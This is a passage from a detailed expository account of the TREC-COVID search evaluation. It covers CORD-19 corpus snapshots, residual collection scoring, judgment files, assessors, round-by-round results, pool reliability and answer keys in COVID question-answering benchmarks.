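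The Allen Institute for AI gives no rule for retracted papers in its notes, and the main file, which lists each paper's metadata, has no column for retraction. Whether a retracted paper stayed in the corpus therefore depended on its source. If the source removed the paper, it could disappear from the next release. If the journal left it online with a retraction notice, as journals usually do, the paper still met the keyword rule and could stay in the corpus unmarked.

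A retraction notice could enter the corpus as a separate paper with its own DOI. The *Lancet*'s notice on the Surgisphere study has "COVID-19" in its title, so it would have matched the keywords, but no column links a notice to the study it retracts. To find answers that rest on retracted papers, an evaluator has to compare the DOIs in the corpus with an outside list of retractions. Removing those papers from the corpus would make the test easier in one respect, because it could no longer be used to check whether a system relies on retracted research.

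### What to record today

A researcher cannot recreate the corpus of April 2020 by taking the last release and keeping only papers published by April. Papers that had since disappeared would be missing, others would have later versions of their text, and old papers added to the corpus after April would be wrongly included. Publication dates are also unreliable. The Allen Institute for AI warns that some publishers enter an unknown date as 31 December, so a paper from March 2020 could appear to have come out nine months later. For a test with an as-of date, the release from that date is a better guide to what a system could have read.

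The first thing to record is therefore the release date. The citation recommended in the Allen Institute for AI's *COVID-19 Open Research Dataset (CORD-19)* (2020) includes that date and the date of access. The release's main file is also worth keeping, because NIST defines the document set solely by the codes in that file. So are the checksums, which show whether a downloaded file differs from the original. The institute archived the 24 April release with a checksum for every file and a change log.

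The researcher then has to report which text the system searched, since a paper may have an abstract, one or more PDF texts and an XML text. Packaged copies of the corpus can leave out some of these texts without the user noticing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for cord19/trec-covid/round3* lists 128,492 documents, the same number that Roberts and colleagues report, but the records it shows contain only a title and an abstract, without the full text. The assessors could read the full article, so a system that searches only abstracts may miss a paper they marked relevant because of a result in the body.

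Anyone who removes duplicates has to describe the rule they used, including how it treats preprints and codes that appear in several rows. Old programs may also need changes, because the format described in the institute's notes dates from 26 May 2020, after the snapshots for the first three TREC-COVID rounds.

Finally, the relevance judgments have to match the release. NIST put the release and the judgment rounds in the names of its qrels files. In "qrels-covid_d3_j0.5-2", "d3" means the file uses the codes of the round 3 release, and "j0.5-2" means it contains the judgments made from the preliminary round through round 2. A file with the same judgments but "d2" in its name can list a different number of papers, because some of the judged papers had left the corpus by round 3.

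## How can systems be scored fairly when documents and judgments change between rounds?

TREC-COVID ran five rounds between April and August 2020 on a growing corpus in which some papers were removed or renamed. After each round, the organisers published the relevance judgments so that teams could improve their systems. Most topics were repeated in the next round, so teams already knew some of the relevant documents. From round 2 on, the organisers therefore scored systems only on papers whose judgments the teams had not yet seen.

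### The five rounds

A round began when the organisers released its topics and published the judgments from the round before. Teams then had between eight and twelve days to submit their runs, each of which could list up to 1,000 articles per topic. Roberts and colleagues give these dates and totals:

| Round | Topics released | Runs due | Topics | Teams | Runs | Judgments so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
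| 1 | 15 April | 23 April | 30 | 56 | 143 | 8,691 |
| 2 | 4 May | 13 May | 35 | 51 | 136 | 20,728 |
| 3 | 26 May | 3 June | 40 | 31 | 79 | 33,068 |
| 4 | 26 June | 6 July | 45 | 27 | 72 | 46,203 |
| 5 | 22 July | 3 August | 50 | 28 | 126 | 69,318 |

Each team could submit up to three runs per round, or up to eight in round 5, so the number of runs rose at the end even though the number of teams hardly increased.

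Organisers with biomedical training wrote the topics. They drew ideas from questions the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine, from discussions by prominent medical accounts on Twitter, and from suggestions they had requested there. They tried to balance laboratory science, clinical medicine and public health. The five topics they added each round filled gaps or followed the news. They added the structure of the virus's spike protein in round 3, vitamin D in round 4, and dexamethasone only in round 5, after the RECOVERY trial's paper on the drug had appeared in July.

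Old topics stayed in every later round, so teams searched for evidence on hydroxychloroquine (topic 28) five times and on dexamethasone only once.

The organisers sorted runs into three types according to how much human help the system had. Automatic runs had none. Feedback runs used the published judgments from earlier rounds but were otherwise automatic. Any other human involvement, even a small change to one query, made a run manual. A team that used its own judgments of articles also had to call its run manual.

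### Why published judgments call for residual scoring

The organisers published the judgments rather than keeping them secret until the end, because developers of public COVID-19 search engines could use them straight away and researchers wanted to study how well systems learn from judgments.

Once the judgments were public, ordinary scoring no longer worked. After round 1, the qrels file listed 38 articles as relevant or partially relevant to hydroxychloroquine. A team could have copied those 38 to the top of its round 2 list and scored a perfect P@20 on that topic without searching. Honest teams had a similar problem, because a system tuned to rank the known relevant papers highly will get an inflated score on those same papers. NIST warned participants that judgments can influence results in subtle ways like this.

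Researchers had met this problem decades earlier in work on relevance feedback, where a person runs a search and marks some of the results as relevant or not. The system then uses the marks to search again, for instance by adding words from the relevant documents to the query. Because the new query resembles those documents, they tend to move to the top of the new list. If the evaluator scores that list in the ordinary way, much of the apparent improvement comes from documents the person has already read.

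The remedy is residual collection scoring, for which NIST refers participants to Gerard Salton and Chris Buckley's 1990 paper *Improving retrieval performance by relevance feedback*. TREC had run relevance feedback tracks in 2008 and 2009, but those gave systems only very small, randomly chosen sets of relevant documents from an existing collection. In TREC-COVID the sets were much larger, and systems could learn from a new batch of judgments in every round.

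To score a run this way, the evaluator deletes, for each topic, every document that already has a published judgment for that topic. The remaining documents move up in rank, and the evaluator scores them using only the new judgments. Because the deletion is done separately for each topic, an article that assessors judged for hydroxychloroquine can still earn credit under remdesivir.

Documents judged "not relevant" also have to be removed. Otherwise a feedback system would gain an advantage by leaving them out, while an automatic system might still return them.

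NIST deleted judged documents from every run, including automatic runs, whose systems had never used the judgments. This was necessary for comparing automatic runs with feedback runs. If automatic runs had kept their judged documents, the two types would have been tested on different collections, and the automatic runs would have had the easier one because it still contained the best-known papers.

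Another solution would have been to score each round only on its five new topics, which had no judgments yet. Roberts and colleagues later proposed a similar benchmark, in which systems train on the older topics and are tested only on the new ones. This is a good test of whether a system can handle an unfamiliar question. It would have been a weak main score for a round, because a single odd topic would have made up a fifth of the average. It also would not have measured what most feedback systems were built to do, which is to find more papers on topics that already had judgments.

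Voorhees notes in *Building Reusable Test Collections* that residual scoring can lower absolute scores and makes them less stable, since each round's scores rely only on that round's judgments. The scores fall because earlier rounds have already removed many of the relevant papers that are easiest to find. Voorhees and colleagues warned in May 2020 that systems would appear to get worse from round to round for this reason alone. The organisers later concluded that one round's judgments had been enough to compare the runs within that round.

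### Judging between the rounds

Each round allowed about two weeks for judging. The organisers introduced half-round judgments so that the assessors could keep working while the teams built their next runs.

In the days after the round 1 deadline, assessors judged articles from the top ranks of the round 1 runs. The organisers then published these judgments, called set 1, and round 2 began. While the teams prepared their round 2 runs, the assessors judged more articles from the round 1 runs, mostly from further down the lists. The organisers held back these judgments, called set 1.5, until round 2 was over. The teams could not have learned from set 1.5, so it was safe to use for scoring round 2.

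The general rule is that round X is scored on sets (X−1).5 and X:

| Round | Judgment sets used for scoring | Judgment sets the teams could already use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 and 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.5 and 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.5 and 3 | 0.5 to 2 |
| 4 | 3.5 and 4 | 0.5 to 3 |
| 5 | 4.5 and 5 | 0.5 to 4 |

Set 0.5 exists because some assessors were available before the first deadline. The organisers made three runs with the search toolkit Anserini and pooled the results to a depth of 40, so the assessors had documents to judge before any team had submitted.

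A large share of the judgments came from the half-rounds. Voorhees (2020), in *Effect on System Rankings of Further Extending Pools for TREC-COVID Round 1*, reports that set 1.5 contained 5,770 judgments, from ranks 8 to 14 of one run per team. Set 2 contained about 4,500 for the same 30 topics, from ranks 1 to 7 of the round 2 runs. More than half of the judgments used to score round 2 on those topics were therefore for articles that systems had found in round 1.

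This used the assessors' time efficiently, but it probably biased the scores slightly towards older papers. Assessors working on set 1.5 saw only articles from the 10 April snapshot, so they could judge papers new to the 1 May snapshot only in set 2. The effect may have been larger in round 3, when more than half of the codes in the corpus were new.

The pools changed from round to round as time allowed. The organisers pooled new topics more deeply than older ones (to rank 15 rather than rank 7 in round 2) so that the new topics could catch up in number of judgments. For set 3 they also pooled seven runs from a parallel competition on Kaggle. Software bugs kept about 250 articles out of that set, and NIST moved them to set 3.5, so they counted towards the scoring of round 4 instead of round 3.

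Not every run contributed to the pools. Teams ranked their own runs by priority, and in round 1 the assessors judged only documents from each team's first choice. A good run outside the pool could receive too low a score. Culpepper (2020) describes a second-choice run from RMIT University that found relevant documents nobody judged until later rounds.

### A preprint under a new code

Residual scoring works only if the evaluator can recognise documents that assessors have already judged. Suppose system X ranks six documents for one topic in the order A, B, C, D, E, F, and that A, B, C and F are relevant. Assessors judged A and C in an earlier round, when C was a preprint. A journal has since published C, and CORD-19 now lists it under a new code.

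System Y returns the same six documents in the order B, F, D, E, A, C. The two systems' precision at rank 3 depends on which documents the evaluator removes:

| Documents removed | Top three of X | P@3 of X | Top three of Y | P@3 of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | 1.0 | B, F, D | 2/3 |
| A | B, C, D | 2/3 | B, F, D | 2/3 |
| A and C | B, D, E | 1/3 | B, F, D | 2/3 |

X looks better on the raw lists. An evaluator who compares codes will remove A but miss C, which leaves the two systems tied. The evaluator must remove both documents to see that Y is better at finding relevant papers nobody knew about.

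The middle row assumes that C enters the new pool and an assessor marks it relevant again. If C stays out of the pool, it counts as not relevant but still occupies a rank. In that case, if only A is removed, the first four documents of X would be B, C, D and E, and P@4 would be 1/4. If C is removed too, they would be B, D, E and F, and P@4 would be 2/4. An unrecognised document can therefore lower a system's score as well as raise it.

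NIST calls such documents "disguised". As in round 3, the lists matching old codes to new ones came too late for the teams, so almost every round 4 run contained disguised documents. The team CincyMedIR, for example, wrote in its run description, archived by NIST, that it had removed documents found in earlier qrels files. If that filter compared only codes, it could not have caught a paper whose code had changed.

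After NIST deleted the disguised documents, most round 4 runs had fewer than 1,000 documents per topic. This had little effect on P@20 and NDCG@20, the two measures the organisers emphasised in that round, because lower-ranked documents moved up into the top 20. A team that had known the new codes could have added more documents at the bottom of its lists, which might have raised its average precision slightly.

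Deleting renamed papers still leaves near-duplicates, because CORD-19 sometimes held both a preprint and its published version. A feedback system that has learned from the preprint will easily find the published article, since most of the text is the same. Unless NIST matched the two, the system would get credit for finding something new. Voorhees lists duplicates in the corpus as one reason almost three quarters of the judged documents were relevant for some topics.

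### Choosing the right judgment file

With five snapshots and ten sets of judgments, it is easy to score a run with the wrong file. Buckley, the co-author of the 1990 paper on relevance feedback, suggested a naming scheme on the TREC-COVID mailing list to prevent this. The file for scoring round 5 is "qrels-covid_d5_j4.5-5":

| Part of the name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| qrels-covid | relevance judgments from TREC-COVID |
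| d5 | document codes from the round 5 snapshot (16 July) |
| j4.5-5 | judgments from set 4.5 and set 5 only |

The file "qrels-covid_d5_j0.5-5" uses the same document codes but contains the judgments from all the rounds. This file, the July snapshot and the 50 topics make up TREC-COVID Complete, the collection for testing new systems after the event. Voorhees and Roberts (2021), in *On the Quality of the TREC_COVID IR Test Collections*, found the collection comparable in quality to earlier TREC collections of its kind.

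Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for cord19/trec-covid/round5* lists 23,151 judgments in the round 5 file, a third of the 69,318 in the complete file. Subtracting the round 4 total from the final total gives 23,115, which is 36 fewer, most likely because the cumulative totals leave out articles that had disappeared and count an article only once if assessors judged it again.

The standard scoring program, trec_eval, ignores the field that records each judgment's round and uses every judgment in the file it is given, so the researcher has to pick the right file. Each part of the file's name helps prevent a different mistake.

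The "j" part matters most to anyone rescoring the original runs. NIST archived the runs as it had scored them, with the previously judged documents already deleted, and no official TREC-COVID score comes from the complete judgment file. If a researcher scores an archived round 5 run with that file, the run will seem to have missed every paper judged relevant in earlier rounds, although the system may have ranked those papers first.

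A mistake in the "d" part leads to what Roberts and colleagues call "phantom documents", which the file lists as relevant although no system could have found them. Suppose a file lists ten relevant articles for a topic, but two are no longer in the corpus. Even a perfect run, which ranks the other eight first, gets an average precision of only 8/10, or 0.80, because the measure divides by all ten.

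### Who made the judgments

Judging the articles required more knowledge of biology and medicine than most people have, and in some rounds the organisers had less than two weeks to get roughly ten thousand documents judged. They recruited three groups of assessors.

| Assessors | Number | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Indexers at the National Library of Medicine | 17 | up to 100 articles each per week, throughout the project |
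| Medical students at Oregon Health & Science University | 10 | mainly the early rounds |
| Recruits with medical or biomedical degrees | 40 | up to 1,000 articles each, mainly the later rounds |

The indexers already did similar work, since their job is to decide which subject headings apply to a biomedical article. The students had time because the pandemic had interrupted their clinical training, and they judged articles as part of an elective course. The Allen Institute for AI paid for the 40 recruits, many of whom came from the organisers' own universities and social networks. Roberts and colleagues admit that this is not a reliable model for future evaluations. Medical students may not be available to later organisers.

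Assessors worked on a web page that showed the topic at the top, a list of articles on the left and the selected article in the middle. If an article existed in several forms, such as an abstract, a preprint and a publisher's PDF, each had its own tab. Assessors did not have to read the whole article. The organisers estimated a rate of 50 articles an hour, or 72 seconds each, which is enough time to find a paper's main conclusion but not to check its methods.

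Only one assessor judged each article for a topic. This is standard practice in search evaluation, and it let the organisers cover twice as many articles as they could have with two assessors per article. Splitting some topics between assessors, which the organisers had to do because time was short, was a greater risk to consistency. Two people may draw the line between "partially relevant" and "not relevant" in different places, so the label on a borderline paper could depend on who judged it. The organisers asked assessors which topics they preferred and tried to keep each assessor on the same topics from round to round.

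The share of judged articles rated fully or partially relevant ranged from 7.9% for the topic on hand sanitiser to 77.3% for the one on cytokine storms, which are dangerous overreactions of the immune system. Roberts and colleagues attribute this variation mostly to how much CORD-19 contained on each subject, but they think the assessors' differing standards also contributed.

### When assessors judged a paper again

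An assessor judges a particular version of a paper. Voorhees and colleagues compared the snapshots of 10 April and 1 May and found that 1,041 of the roughly 51,000 papers in the older one had changed. Most of the changes were small edits, but 284 papers had gained an abstract or full text. An assessor who had seen only a title in April might well judge the paper differently in May.

Assessors therefore judged a changed paper again for every topic under which they had judged the old version. The complete file keeps only the latest of these judgments. What the organisers did in other cases depended on the kind of change:

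| What changed | What happened to the judgment |
|---|---|
| The paper's text | Assessors judged the paper again |
| The paper's code | The judgment stayed, under the new code |
| The paper left the corpus | NIST left the judgment out of files for later snapshots |
| The medical evidence on the topic | The judgment stayed as it was |

Judging papers again kept the cumulative file accurate but did little for systems in the next round, because residual scoring measures whether a system can find new papers, not new results in old ones. As written, NIST's rule for round 4 removed every document in the cumulative file for a topic, even if its text had changed. Suppose a preprint described only the design of a trial in May, and a revised version added the results in June. If assessors had judged the May version, a system would get no credit for returning the June version, even though it was the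 first to answer the question.

### A relevant paper can be wrong

The last row of the table follows from TREC-COVID's definition of relevance. An article was relevant if it answered the topic's question on its own, whether or not the answer was correct. The French study of hydroxychloroquine was therefore as relevant in July, after the RECOVERY trial had changed the answer, as it had been in April. A retraction would not necessarily have changed the label either. Voorhees and colleagues mention retraction as one way a paper can change, but an assessor rejudging a retracted paper would have had only the same three labels to choose from.

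While the answer on hydroxychloroquine was changing, assessors kept judging more articles for the topic. After round 1, they had judged 180 and found 38 (21%) at least partially relevant. By the end, they had judged 1,103 and found 617 (56%) at least partially relevant. These counts don't separate articles that supported the drug from articles that didn't. One system could fill its top ten with early studies that reported a benefit, another with trials that found none, and both would have a P@10 of 1.0.

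Defining relevance this way suits people writing systematic reviews, who need every study of a drug, including those that later trials contradicted. It also suits the assessors' working conditions, since 72 seconds is too short to settle a medical controversy. Because the label does not depend on the state of the evidence, it remains valid when the evidence changes. If assessors had marked papers as right or wrong, the organisers would have had to review all the hydroxychloroquine judgments in June.

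For a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, though, a system that filters out outdated early work would be more useful. On TREC-COVID Complete, such a system loses credit for leaving out any outdated paper that assessors marked relevant. To reward it, an evaluator would need a separate label for whether a paper's finding still stands, and would have to revise that label whenever the evidence changed.

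## What did the TREC-COVID rounds show, and can scores from different rounds be compared?

Over five rounds, 92 teams submitted 556 runs to TREC-COVID, and the final judgment file contains 69,318 judgments. Some teams changed their names between rounds, so the number of teams may be a little lower. The best score rose in every round, but so much else changed that the rise does not measure progress. Comparisons within a round are safer, and they show that systems using the published judgments came to score higher than systems that did not.

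### The best score in each round

Roberts and colleagues list the best automatic and feedback runs of each round, ranked by NDCG. These came first:

| Round | Team | Type of run | NDCG | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sabir | automatic | 0.608 at rank 10 | 0.780 at rank 5 |
| 2 | CMT | feedback | 0.677 at rank 10 | 0.760 at rank 5 |
| 3 | covidex | feedback | 0.774 at rank 10 | 0.860 at rank 5 |
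| 4 | unique_ptr | feedback | 0.784 at rank 20 | 0.821 at rank 20 |
| 5 | unique_ptr | feedback | 0.850 at rank 20 | 0.876 at rank 20 |

The list leaves out manual runs. In Round 1, six of those scored higher than sabir's run on NDCG@10.

From 0.608 to 0.850 looks like an improvement of 40%. But at least seven things differed between the first and last rounds, and they would not all have pushed the score the same way:

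| | Round 1 | Round 5 | Likely effect on the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off for NDCG | rank 10 | rank 20 | lower |
| Topics | 30 | 50 | unclear |
| Articles in the corpus | 51,103 | 191,175 | unclear |
| New judgments per topic | about 290 | about 460 | higher |
| Earlier judgments whose articles NIST removed before scoring | none | about 46,000 | lower |
| Earlier judgments that teams could learn from | none | about 46,000 | higher |
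| Teams | 56 | 28 | higher, if the weaker teams left |

Nobody can separate these effects using the published scores. The median score for a topic also tended to rise over the rounds, even among automatic runs, which could not use the judgments. Roberts and colleagues suggest this may be because weaker teams dropped out. They also found that the topics' order of difficulty changed between rounds. This happened partly because the corpus had gained different papers on each topic.

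Rounds 4 and 5 are the closest pair, since they used the same cut-off. Three teams placed a run in the top five both times, and their best runs scored as follows:

| Team | NDCG@20, Round 4 → 5 | MAP, Round 4 → 5 | Bpref, Round 4 → 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| unique_ptr | 0.78 → 0.85 | 0.47 → 0.47 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| covidex | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| udel_fang | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.37 | 0.62 → 0.55 |

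All three teams improved on NDCG but got worse on bpref (binary preference), which ignores unjudged documents and penalises a run for ranking documents judged not relevant above relevant ones. Whether the teams made progress between June and July therefore depends on the measure, even before accounting for the five new topics and the 33,000 extra articles.

From Round 2 on, the organisers provided common baselines, which the University of Waterloo submitted as runs made with the search toolkit Anserini. A team's lead over a baseline in the same round is more informative than its raw score, because both runs are evaluated on the same documents, topics and judgments. But the size of that lead can still depend on which topics the round included.

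### What changed within the rounds

The top automatic run in Round 1, from sabir, used no machine learning and no biomedical knowledge. Neural networks were already common in search research, but in April 2020 there were no COVID-19 relevance judgments to train them on.

Once judgments were available, feedback runs took over the top of the rankings. Roberts and colleagues counted the automatic runs among the best by NDCG:

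| Round | Runs submitted | Automatic runs in the top 10 | Automatic runs in the top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 136 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 79 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 72 | 0 | 9 |
| 5 | 126 | 0 | 0 |

The best automatic run in Round 5 ranked 33rd. Teams submitted 49 automatic runs in that round, 39% of the total, and some came from the teams with the best feedback runs, so lack of effort does not explain the low ranking. If feedback had made no difference, about ten of the top 25 runs would have been automatic.

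Roberts and colleagues conclude that systems based on machine learning do better as information about a pandemic accumulates, but the comparison supports a narrower claim. Some automatic systems also used neural networks. SLEDGE, for example, used one trained on scientific text to reorder the results of a keyword search. The feedback runs differed in having access to relevance judgments on the same topics. In Round 5, 45 of the 50 topics had such judgments, so the result mainly shows that examples of judged papers help a system find more papers on the same question.

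Small score differences between the top teams mean little. In Round 3, covidex beat the next team by 0.774 to 0.772 on NDCG@10, but that team and two others in the top five had a higher P@5. The organisers could not tell which measure best reflected what a doctor or researcher needed, because the people they needed to study were busy with the pandemic.

### Which features of a system helped

Chen and Hersh (2021), in *A comparative analysis of system features used in the TREC-COVID information retrieval challenge*, looked for system features associated with higher scores. They read the descriptions teams submitted with their runs and recorded which features each run used. They fitted regressions for five measures, first with one feature at a time and then with all the significant features together. After removing very poor runs and those with too little description, they had 110 runs from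 Round 2 and 111 from Round 5.

In Round 2, adding related terms to the query was associated with higher scores on most measures, as was fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples). Fine-tuning helped whether the examples came from the Round 1 judgments, the text of CORD-19 or MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing search queries with labelled documents.

By Round 5 the advantage of fine-tuning had mostly disappeared. Systems still tended to score higher if they included the topic's question in the query or used TF-IDF, an old method that gives more weight to words that are frequent in a document but rare in the corpus. Using judged articles as feedback had a significant benefit on only one of the five measures.

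This can be true even though the top 25 in Round 5 contained no automatic runs, because a regression estimates an average over good and bad implementations, while the top of a ranking shows what the best ones achieved. Chen and Hersh also note that by Round 5 many teams had built similar systems, which ran a keyword search and then reordered the results with a neural network. When most runs share a design, a regression has little variation from which to estimate that design's effect.

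When tested alone, use of the topic's narrative was associated with lower scores in both rounds. This makes sense because some narratives described what the searcher did not want, and a system that only matches words will search for those things.

The other findings deserve caution. Teams described their systems in very uneven detail, and Chen and Hersh assumed a default when a description did not mention the text or query used. A few techniques appeared in only two or three runs, so one team's poor implementation may explain why a technique seemed harmful. Chen and Hersh say it remains unclear which broad methods lead to high scores on the collection.

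### Can shallow pools rank systems reliably?

Even a comparison within one round depends on the judgments. The Round 1 pools were only seven documents deep, but different systems often return the same papers, so most runs had more than 20 of their first 50 documents judged on a typical topic.

Several participants still worried about runs outside the pool. *Effect on System Rankings of Extending Pools in TREC-COVID Round 1* (Voorhees, 2020) rescored the Round 1 runs with pools twice as deep to test whether further judging would change the rankings. A month later, Voorhees added the judgments from Round 2, many of which were for documents that feedback runs had found.

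Both tests compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Tau was above 0.95 for all four measures in the first test and close to 0.95 in the second. The 143 runs form 10,153 pairs, so a tau of 0.95 means about 250 pairs changed order.

That is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but a single run could still move a long way. The unpooled RMIT University run that Culpepper described rose 33 places on P@5 and 21 on NDCG@10 in the second test. A run that overtakes 33 others changes the order of only 0.3% of the pairs, so tau barely changes. Voorhees concluded that a good system could go unrecognised if only the Round 1 judgments were used.

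A stable ranking can also contain many differences too small to trust. In *Bayesian System Inference On Shallow Pools*, Benham, Moffat and Culpepper analysed the Round 1 runs that contributed to the pool, leaving out the worst quarter. They could distinguish the best run from only 17–20 of the other 41, depending on the statistical model.

The final collection, TREC-COVID Complete, has far more judgments, and Voorhees and Roberts found no apparent problems when they applied the existing quality tests to it. Roberts and colleagues, citing that work, expect that more judging would probably raise the scores but hardly change the order of the systems. Voorhees and Roberts were more guarded, noting that no test can prove a collection's quality and that this collection violates rules of thumb researchers had previously used.

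One such rule treats a topic's judgments as too incomplete if more than a third of the judged documents are relevant. Eight of the 30 topics failed it after Round 1, and 33 of the 50 fail it in the final file. For the topic on the inflammatory response to COVID-19, assessors judged 1,920 articles and found 1,383 at least partially relevant.

*Too Many Relevants* (Voorhees, Craswell and Lin, 2022) describes a TREC collection from 2021 whose much larger corpus contained so many relevant documents that the assessors ran out of time before finding an adequate sample, so the collection was not reusable. The usual quality tests did not work either, because they rely on systems' scores, which the missing judgments had made unreliable. TREC-COVID Complete is probably more reusable, since it had more judgments per topic than most collections, but for its broadest topics, passing those tests is weak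 evidence of reusability.

### New systems find papers nobody judged

A different kind of check is to judge the documents found by systems that did not contribute to the pool. Thakur and colleagues did this for nine systems in *BEIR* (2021), which introduced a benchmark of 18 search datasets, including TREC-COVID. They counted how many of each system's top ten documents had no judgment, then made the 980 missing judgments themselves, following the original guidelines and without knowing which system had returned each document.

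| System | How it ranks documents | Unjudged in top 10 | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25+CE | word matching, then reordering by a neural network | 1.6% | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| docT5query | word matching, with generated questions added to each document | 2.8% | 0.713 | 0.714 |
| ColBERT | comparing a vector for each word | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |
| BM25 | word matching | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
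| ANCE | comparing one vector per text | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| SPARTA | word matching with learned weights | 12.4% | 0.538 | 0.624 |
| TAS-B | comparing one vector per text | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| DeepCT | word matching with learned weights | 19.4% | 0.406 | 0.472 |
| DPR | comparing one vector per text | 30.6% | 0.332 | 0.445 |

These systems represent meaning as vectors, or lists of numbers, so they can find a relevant paper that shares few words with the query. ANCE had scored slightly below BM25, the standard word-matching formula. After the gaps were filled, it led BM25 by 6.7 points and moved from fifth place to joint second. Of the 36 pairs of systems, three swapped places and one became a tie.

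Thakur and colleagues conclude that the pool favours word matching. That is largely right, but DeepCT, which also matches words, had more unjudged documents than ANCE. More generally, a system probably loses credit when it behaves unlike the systems that built the pool. Those systems grew more alike over the rounds, according to Roberts and colleagues, so later pools may have added less variety than their size suggests.

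Missing judgments do not explain every low score. TAS-B gained 7.4 points from the new judgments but still finished far behind ANCE. It tended to return very short records, with a median length of ten words, compared with 160 for ANCE.

The NIST results and the BEIR results are compatible because they concern different systems. NIST's two checks on Round 1 found that more judging would mostly not reorder the systems that took part in 2020, whereas BEIR tested systems that had not taken part. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) points out that checks like NIST's use only runs that existed when the collection was built, so they can miss a problem that a test like BEIR's finds. The same paper found that TREC-8, a collection from the 1990s, scored new neural systems fairly, so age alone does not make a collection unreliable.

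Anyone who tests a new system on TREC-COVID should therefore report how many of its top-ranked documents have no relevance judgment. If two systems have similarly few unjudged documents, Voorhees considers the comparison stable for most measures. If the numbers differ greatly, she advises using a measure that is robust to missing judgments or requiring a larger difference in scores. Labelling the unjudged documents, as Thakur and colleagues did, is better still, but the new labels need to be published so that others can use them.

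### The four benchmarks

Roberts and colleagues propose four ways to use the collection now that the rounds are over. These ways differ in which judgments a system may learn from and which count towards its score.

| Benchmark | What a system may learn from | What it is scored on | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | no judgments | all 50 topics on the July 2020 snapshot | How well does the system search a fixed corpus? |
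| Chronological | no judgments | each round's snapshot, with all judgments up to that round | Does the system work better early or late in a pandemic? |
| Chronological-ML | judgments on earlier topics | only the topics new to that round | Can it apply what it has learned to a new question? |
| Residual | judgments from earlier rounds | only the new judgments | Can it find more papers on a question it already knows? |

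Chronological keeps the system fixed while the literature changes, which the original rounds could not do. One system's five scores are still not directly comparable, because the later judgment files are much larger. A sounder use is to run two systems on all five snapshots and see whether the gap between their scores grows or shrinks.

Chronological-ML most closely resembles the situation in June 2020, when people suddenly needed evidence on dexamethasone and nobody had judged any papers on it. But each round after the first adds only five topics. Residual has many more topics and matches how the feedback runs were originally scored, but it is less informative about performance on unfamiliar questions.

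### What the frozen collection can still test

NIST offers Complete for download and archives the earlier topics, judgments and runs. The best-documented later use is in BEIR, which includes a frozen copy. *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023), which set up the benchmark's official leaderboard, lists TREC-COVID with 50 queries, 171,332 documents and 66,336 judgments. Complete has about 20,000 more documents and 3,000 more judgments, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

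BEIR tests "zero-shot" search, in which a system gets no training examples from the dataset. TREC-COVID suits this purpose because it tests whether a system trained on ordinary web searches can handle specialised medical papers. BEIR uses the same two measures for every dataset, NDCG@10 and recall@100. Recall@100 is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results, and it suits TREC-COVID poorly unless the evaluator adjusts it. The topic on inflammatory response, for example, has 1,383 articles known to be relevant, so even a perfect list of 100 would contain only 7% of them.

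TREC-COVID was unusual because its collection kept changing, and freezing the collection removed that feature. A system tested on the July 2020 snapshot never has to add new papers, drop withdrawn ones or detect changes to a preprint. It also gets no new topics, and no judgments to learn from between searches. A team could therefore score well with a system that would take months to update.

The test has also become less like the original over time. In April 2020 no system could have learned from the judgments, because they did not exist. They have now been public for years, and a recent language model's training data may include the topics, the judgments or later accounts of the pandemic. A high score from such a model may partly reflect knowledge that nobody had in 2020. The four benchmarks restrict which judgments a team may use, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned.

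## Should an answer count because a document states it or because it is true?

TREC-COVID's assessors could mark a paper relevant without deciding whether its conclusion was right. Evaluators who score answers need an answer key, and they must choose its source. They can take each answer from a single article. They can accept every answer that appears anywhere in the documents, true or false, as EPIC-QA's organisers did in 2020. Or they can use outside medical sources to fix one answer to each question beforehand, as the TREC Health Misinformation track's organisers did that year. This choice determines whether a system gains or loses credit for repeating an outdated answer.

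### Answers taken from a single article

Each entry in CovidQA, a question set from April 2020, consists of a question, an article and the answer in that article. Goodwin and colleagues count 124 entries from 85 articles. COVID-QA, a separate set from the same year, also takes each answer from the text of one article.

An answer that counts because a document states it rarely goes out of date, since the question is really about what the document says. Suppose an entry asks whether hydroxychloroquine lowers patients' viral load and points to the French study of March 2020. The correct answer is "yes" because the study reported that it did, and no later trial can change what it reported. The answer key would need revision only if the article changed, as preprints often do.

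These sets are a good test of whether a system can find an answer in a text, but not of whether it should have relied on that text. A system that searched the whole literature and answered from a larger and better trial could score zero.

### Why EPIC-QA accepted false answers

For each question in EPIC-QA, whether from experts or the general public, a system returned a ranked list of up to 1,000 passages. A passage was one or more consecutive sentences from a single paragraph of a paper or a single section of a web page.

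In *Overview of the 2020 Epidemic Question Answering Track*, Goodwin, Demner-Fushman and colleagues (2020) explain that EPIC-QA counted any statement that answered the question as valid, whether or not it was accurate. They wanted to explore the "landscape of answers" in the documents, including incorrect answers that people might have found on their own, and they regarded this as an intermediate step. Goodwin and colleagues (2022) add that a statement could count even if it was already inaccurate when it was written. EPIC-QA therefore did not require an answer to be true by today's evidence or justified at the time, which are the usual standards for correctness.

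This rule fits poorly with another of their aims, to evaluate how well systems give "timely and accurate" answers. The assessors never recorded accuracy, so the scores could not measure it.

The organisers tried to keep misinformation out of the documents for the public's questions in the main evaluation by taking Reddit threads only from a heavily moderated science forum and news pages only from selected websites. In effect, they considered accuracy when choosing sources but not when marking answers. Filtering by source cannot remove an answer that was reasonable when a good newspaper printed it but that later evidence overturned. The collection held 114,645 news pages from January to April 2020 and 2,739 pages from health agencies as they stood on 9 October, so an April news story and an October agency page could give opposite advice and both earn credit.

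### How the assessors built the key

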